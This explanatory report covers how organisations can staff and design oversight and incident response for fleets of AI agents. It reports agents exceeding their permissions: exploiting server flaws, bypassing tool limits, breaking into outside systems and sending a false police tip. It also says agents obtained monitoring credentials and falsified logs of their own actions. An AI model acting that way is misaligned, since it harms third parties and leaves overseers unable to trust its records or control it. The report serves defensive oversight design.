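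Stopping new launches works only if running agents finish soon. If tasks last 30 minutes on average and their lengths vary at random, as in the simple queue, half of the running agents will have finished after about 21 minutes. If tasks average eight hours, that takes five and a half hours, so the team would have to pause running agents too.

Google limits the load on the engineers who keep its services running. Its book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) says an incident takes six hours of work on average, including the repair and the written review, so an engineer on a 12-hour shift should get no more than two. All operational work together should take up at most half of the engineers' time. If a service pushes them over that limit, they can pass the excess work to the developers who built it. In extreme cases, they can stop answering its alerts until the developers have made it more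 reliable.

The right to send work back would work well for AI agents, because the people who decide to launch more agents are often not the ones who answer alerts at night. A research group that wanted twice as many agents would have to halve the alerts per agent or supply more responders. But Google's limits are only targets, and a shared fault can still cause 20 incidents in one shift. Two six-hour incidents also fill a 12-hour shift, so even an engineer within the limit may have to postpone the written review.

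### Anthropic removes a source of incidents

A company can also reduce what its agents can do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude that its developers did not intend. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the cases to have had minimal real-world impact.

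In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay includes both the time before anyone noticed the tip and the time Anthropic then took to tell the police, so it does not establish that Anthropic's reviewers were overloaded. The incident shows that an agent's mistakes can become a problem for staff at another organisation who never agreed to oversee it.

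Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). An agent without internet access can't submit a form to the police, so nobody has to check whether it did. This protects against failures whether they are fast, numerous or adversarial. However, tests that need the live web must wait or use copies of websites, and the copies may reveal less about how the agent behaves in real use.

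The suspension covered evaluations, while some of the reported actions happened during ordinary internal work. Anthropic thinks telling Claude more clearly what it was allowed to do could have prevented some of the failures, but people give agents vague tasks every day.

Switching off an agent's access also has to work. In four earlier incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

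Teams have less to oversee when their organisation runs AI agents only where they are needed. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, wrote guidance on agentic AI with agencies from four other countries. They advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including getting rid of low-value processes.

### Stop by default

A stop by default limits harm before anyone understands what went wrong, which makes it the best of the six designs against fast failures. Exchanges use one when they pause trading in a share, and OpenAI's pause rule comes close. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a quicker version, in which a classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the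 task and alerts a person. If that person is busy, the task restarts later, but the action has still been blocked.

The design also helps when there are many failures, because unreviewed work waits instead of going ahead. But it protects only against behaviour that the trigger detects. A classifier built to detect probing or escape would probably have let the false tip through, because sending it involved neither.

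How disruptive a stop is depends on who can take over the work. Pausing an experiment delays research, but a factory that stops its control software needs people who can run the plant without it. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of industrial companies in which 15% said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. A company that hands essential work to agents will face the same limit. If it has no fallback, managers will be under strong pressure to override the stop.

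### Filtering and grouping

Refineries group alarms that have the same cause, and AI triage can do this for agents' alerts. Some reviews are too large for any realistic number of people to do without AI triage. When Anthropic searched for further break-ins like the four it had found, it started with about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out those with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. Reading those 9.2 million at one minute each would have taken one person about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work.

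The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This was a useful but undemanding check, because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of tests that turned out to have internet access, so a better filter would not have found it.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests because there is so much data. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports his testimony and adds that US agencies advise against relying on AI systems alone. If Painter is right, the monitoring systems' errors matter more at these companies than the number of human reviewers.

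A team can estimate how many real problems its filter discards by reading a random sample of the discarded alerts. If a sample of 300 includes no real problem, fewer than about 1% of all discarded alerts are likely to be real. With 100,000 discarded alerts, that could still mean 1,000 missed problems. Sampling is also a poor defence against an adversary, who may need the filter to discard only one real alert.

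### Reserve staff and mutual aid

Companies that rarely have surges on the same day can share a reserve. Suppose five companies each have a surge on 2% of days and need three extra responders on those days. Separate reserves would take 15 people. A shared reserve of six can serve two companies at once, and if the surges are independent, three or more companies will need it on the same day only about once in 35 years. But if one flaw hits all five companies, the six responders can help only two.

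The second situation looks more realistic for AI agents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists incidents that came to light within about three weeks in July and August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot AI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed some, and researchers found others. Several had happened months earlier, but the companies were investigating at the same time. Attackers can also cause simultaneous surges. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports a US government alert that AI attack tools let intruders target more organisations faster, though with familiar methods.

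Governments could maintain a reserve that no single company would pay for. Slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026) for NIST, the US standards agency, quote a federal plan to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, such as the fly-away kits of portable tools that responders take to the site of an incident. Skilled people may be harder to provide, because understaffed teams have few to lend. In a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT security and governance, 56% of respondents said their teams were understaffed (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*).

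Borrowed responders also need accounts, access to records and an explanation of how the agents work. If a regular team member spends an hour briefing each of four helpers during an incident, the team loses half a working day of that person's time. A joint briefing every few months would disrupt the team less.

### Decision rights at the front line

In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that people who oversee AI agents need the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating problems. Knight Capital's staff had no switch or procedure for halting the router. OpenAI's responders could stop a test, but the leaders of the 5 July response lacked information that their colleagues had. Giving either group more authority would have solved only part of its problem.

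Who has the authority to pause agents matters most when many decisions arrive together. If a director takes ten minutes to consider each pause and eight requests come in at once, the last engineer waits 80 minutes for an answer. Engineers who can pause agents themselves don't have to wait for approval.

Toyota's assembly lines combine this right with a default stop. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. If the leader doesn't clear the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops. The worker doesn't have to decide whether the problem is serious enough to stop the line, which makes it easier to pull the cord.

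According to Johnson, US agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That is sensible for restarts, because the paused agents do no further harm while an executive reads the evidence. But pauses would again have to wait in the director's queue. A company could let any responder pause an agent, as long as an executive is told at once and decides whether to restart it.

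The engineer on duty may not know that an agent supplies data to fifty others, so the right to stop agents should come with an up-to-date list of what depends on each one. The right is also of little use if managers punish people who stop an agent and turn out to be wrong.

### Measuring margin and running exercises

ISACA found that 71% of organisations had run no AI incident exercise, 30% had not begun work on their response, and only 3% had mature, formal runbooks (step-by-step instructions). Mascellino lists data leaks, AI-assisted phishing and employees' misuse of AI as the scenarios such exercises would cover, so the share of organisations that have rehearsed stopping their own agents may be well below 29%.

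An untested plan can fail in ordinary security work too. When CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helped a federal agency respond to an intrusion, it found that the agency had never exercised its response plan and had not continuously reviewed its security alerts. One case can't show how much an exercise would have helped, but a drill that began with a realistic alert could have revealed both weaknesses.

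Drills are better at finding faults than at proving that a team is reliable. A single failed drill can reveal a missing password or an unanswered pager. But if a team pauses its agents in time in ten drills out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. After 30 successes out of 30, which would take two and a half years at one drill a month, the rate could still be nearly 10%.

Teams can use another company's incident as a low-effort exercise. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. TechTarget reports that one of the three incidents Anthropic found had gone undetected for months.

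Measurements fail when people try to improve the number rather than the work it is meant to measure, as some did under the four-hour waiting-time target in British emergency departments. A team should therefore pair each measure of speed with one of quality, such as the share of planted dangerous requests that reviewers refuse.

### What the US guidance covers

In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the government's preferred term for AI, and divides the practices into five stages:

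- **Prepare:** (1) design and implement technical controls, and (2) build the readiness of the organisation and its staff.
- **Detect:** (3) monitor for unexpected activity, and (4) validate and secure the monitors.
- **Respond:** (5) collect, keep and analyse evidence, and (6) mitigate and shut down undesired activity.
- **Recover:** (7) verify and strengthen containment before agents resume.
- **Report:** (8) coordinate with affected parties, (9) notify the government, and (10) share information publicly.

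The guidance is clearest on stopping by default. It recommends a written policy that sets a response for each defined scenario, software that enforces the policy automatically, and a quick way to block or end an agent's activity. It also recommends drills and severity scores. To reduce load at the source, it recommends limiting agents' access to what their tasks require. It has two separate practices for monitoring, one of which concerns whether the monitors can be trusted.

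None of the ten practices covers how many agents a team of a given size should oversee, or whether a company should keep responders in reserve. The FAA and Google both quantify what their staff can handle. If a company ran good drills with six responders and then tripled its agents, the drills would no longer be much evidence of its readiness.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. They do not treat an agent obeying instructions that an attacker planted in a document as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction is reasonable for choosing a long-term remedy, but responders often can't make it when the alert arrives, so they need one procedure that works before they know who is responsible.

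The definition of a near-miss is more helpful because it covers events that caused no control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The network scanning that OpenAI's responders traced on 27 June would have counted at least as a near-miss, giving them a reason to record and escalate it even if they thought the test could continue.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask companies to coordinate with affected parties and to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary and mainly address the organisation running the agents, so a victim such as Hugging Face still depends on that organisation to notice the incident, investigate it and get in touch.

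### Slack, false stops and deliberate stops

Spare capacity is expensive, and most of the time it appears to do nothing. Three extra responders at $200,000 each cost $600,000 a year. They pay for themselves if they prevent a $10 million loss more than about once every 17 years. Few companies can estimate that frequency well, so finance departments will often regard the benefit as speculative when the cost is certain.

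Google's rule offers a partial answer. The half of its engineers' time that is not spent on operations goes to projects, which can wait during an emergency. On ordinary days, the company gets useful work from this reserve. This works as long as managers let projects slip. If every project has a fixed deadline, engineers have no spare time to respond to an emergency.

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners published government guidance, quoted in the newsletter TinyFish, that advised organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until methods for securing and testing agents mature. Organisations don't have to follow this advice, and a competitor that ignores it will have lower costs until something goes wrong.

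False stops are harder to defend because they annoy the people whose support the rule needs. Suppose that a stop costs *S*, that letting a real problem continue costs *H*, and that a share *p* of alerts are real. Stopping is worthwhile when

p > S/H

If a stop costs $5,000 and a real problem costs $1 million, the team should stop even if only one alert in 150 is real. This rule would save money, but staff would experience 149 needless stops for every useful one. They would understandably want to switch the rule off, as the drillers at Pryor Trust did with their alarms.

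Making each stop cheaper is more promising than asking people to be patient. A team can pause one agent instead of the whole fleet and save that agent's work so it can resume where it stopped. If this cuts the cost of a stop from $5,000 to $500, the 149 false stops cost about $75,000 instead of $745,000. Publishing what the useful stops prevented would also help, because colleagues notice interruptions more easily than the harm they prevent.

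An attacker who learns what triggers a stop can cause one on purpose. Stopping a coding agent is usually still worthwhile, because the defender loses some hours of work but the attacker gains no access. Such a stop does more harm than good if the agent helps to run a hospital or a power grid, where the attacker may want the interruption itself. These systems need narrower stops, a fallback that people have practised, and stronger evidence before a stop spreads from one agent to all of them.

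An attacker could also cause false stops for weeks until the team loosens the trigger, then attack. People who are tired of the stops should therefore not be able to loosen the trigger on their own during a busy shift. Someone outside the shift should first check who or what has been setting it off.

### Where lessons from older industries fail

Hospitals, airlines and refineries grow slowly enough for staffing to keep up if managers choose to pay for it. A company can double its agents from 200 to 400 in minutes, but training another responder takes months. Agents can also start other agents, so the number may grow without anyone deciding to add more. A yearly staffing review would come far too late, so the software that launches agents has to refuse new ones when the team's margin is too small.

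Copies also share flaws, a problem older industries have had limited experience with. In August 2023, the main flight-planning system of NATS, Britain's air traffic control service, shut itself down after receiving a flight plan it could not process. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, all within 20 seconds. NATS then restricted traffic to what its staff could handle while they entered flight plans by hand. This was possible because people could still do the work, and because the fault stopped the software instead of making it behave badly.

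A fleet of identical agents is more exposed than a human organisation, since a flaw in one is probably present in all. Differences between people give human organisations some protection. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, argue that people's varied knowledge and personalities add friction to group work, which helps them notice problems and change course. A nurse may object to a bad instruction that a colleague would follow. The paper does not measure this effect, and some human groups go along with bad plans too.

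Copying also has advantages. A team can often pause an agent, save its state and study it, whereas an air traffic controller can't pause an aircraft in flight. The team can also run a copy through the same incident a thousand times with small changes, which a hospital can't do with an evening shift. Exercises are therefore much easier to run for AI agents than for most older systems, at least for the parts that don't involve people.

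Another difficulty is that agents increasingly deal with agents from other companies. As Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation that governs every agent can act on the whole system, but it can't when several organisations share an environment. Air traffic controllers will refuse take-off to an airline that ignores flow control, but no authority on the open internet can hold back another company's agents while an overloaded team recovers.

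Finally, an agent may be able to reach the tools that responders use, whereas a refinery pump can't alter the alarm list. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool, and some falsified the records of their own actions. A team that measures its margin from such records may think it has time to spare when it doesn't. It should keep its logs, its means of stopping agents and its contact list on systems the agents can't reach, and hold at least one exercise without its usual tools. London's dispatchers could go back to paper and telephones when their software locked up in November 1992 because they had worked that way only weeks before.
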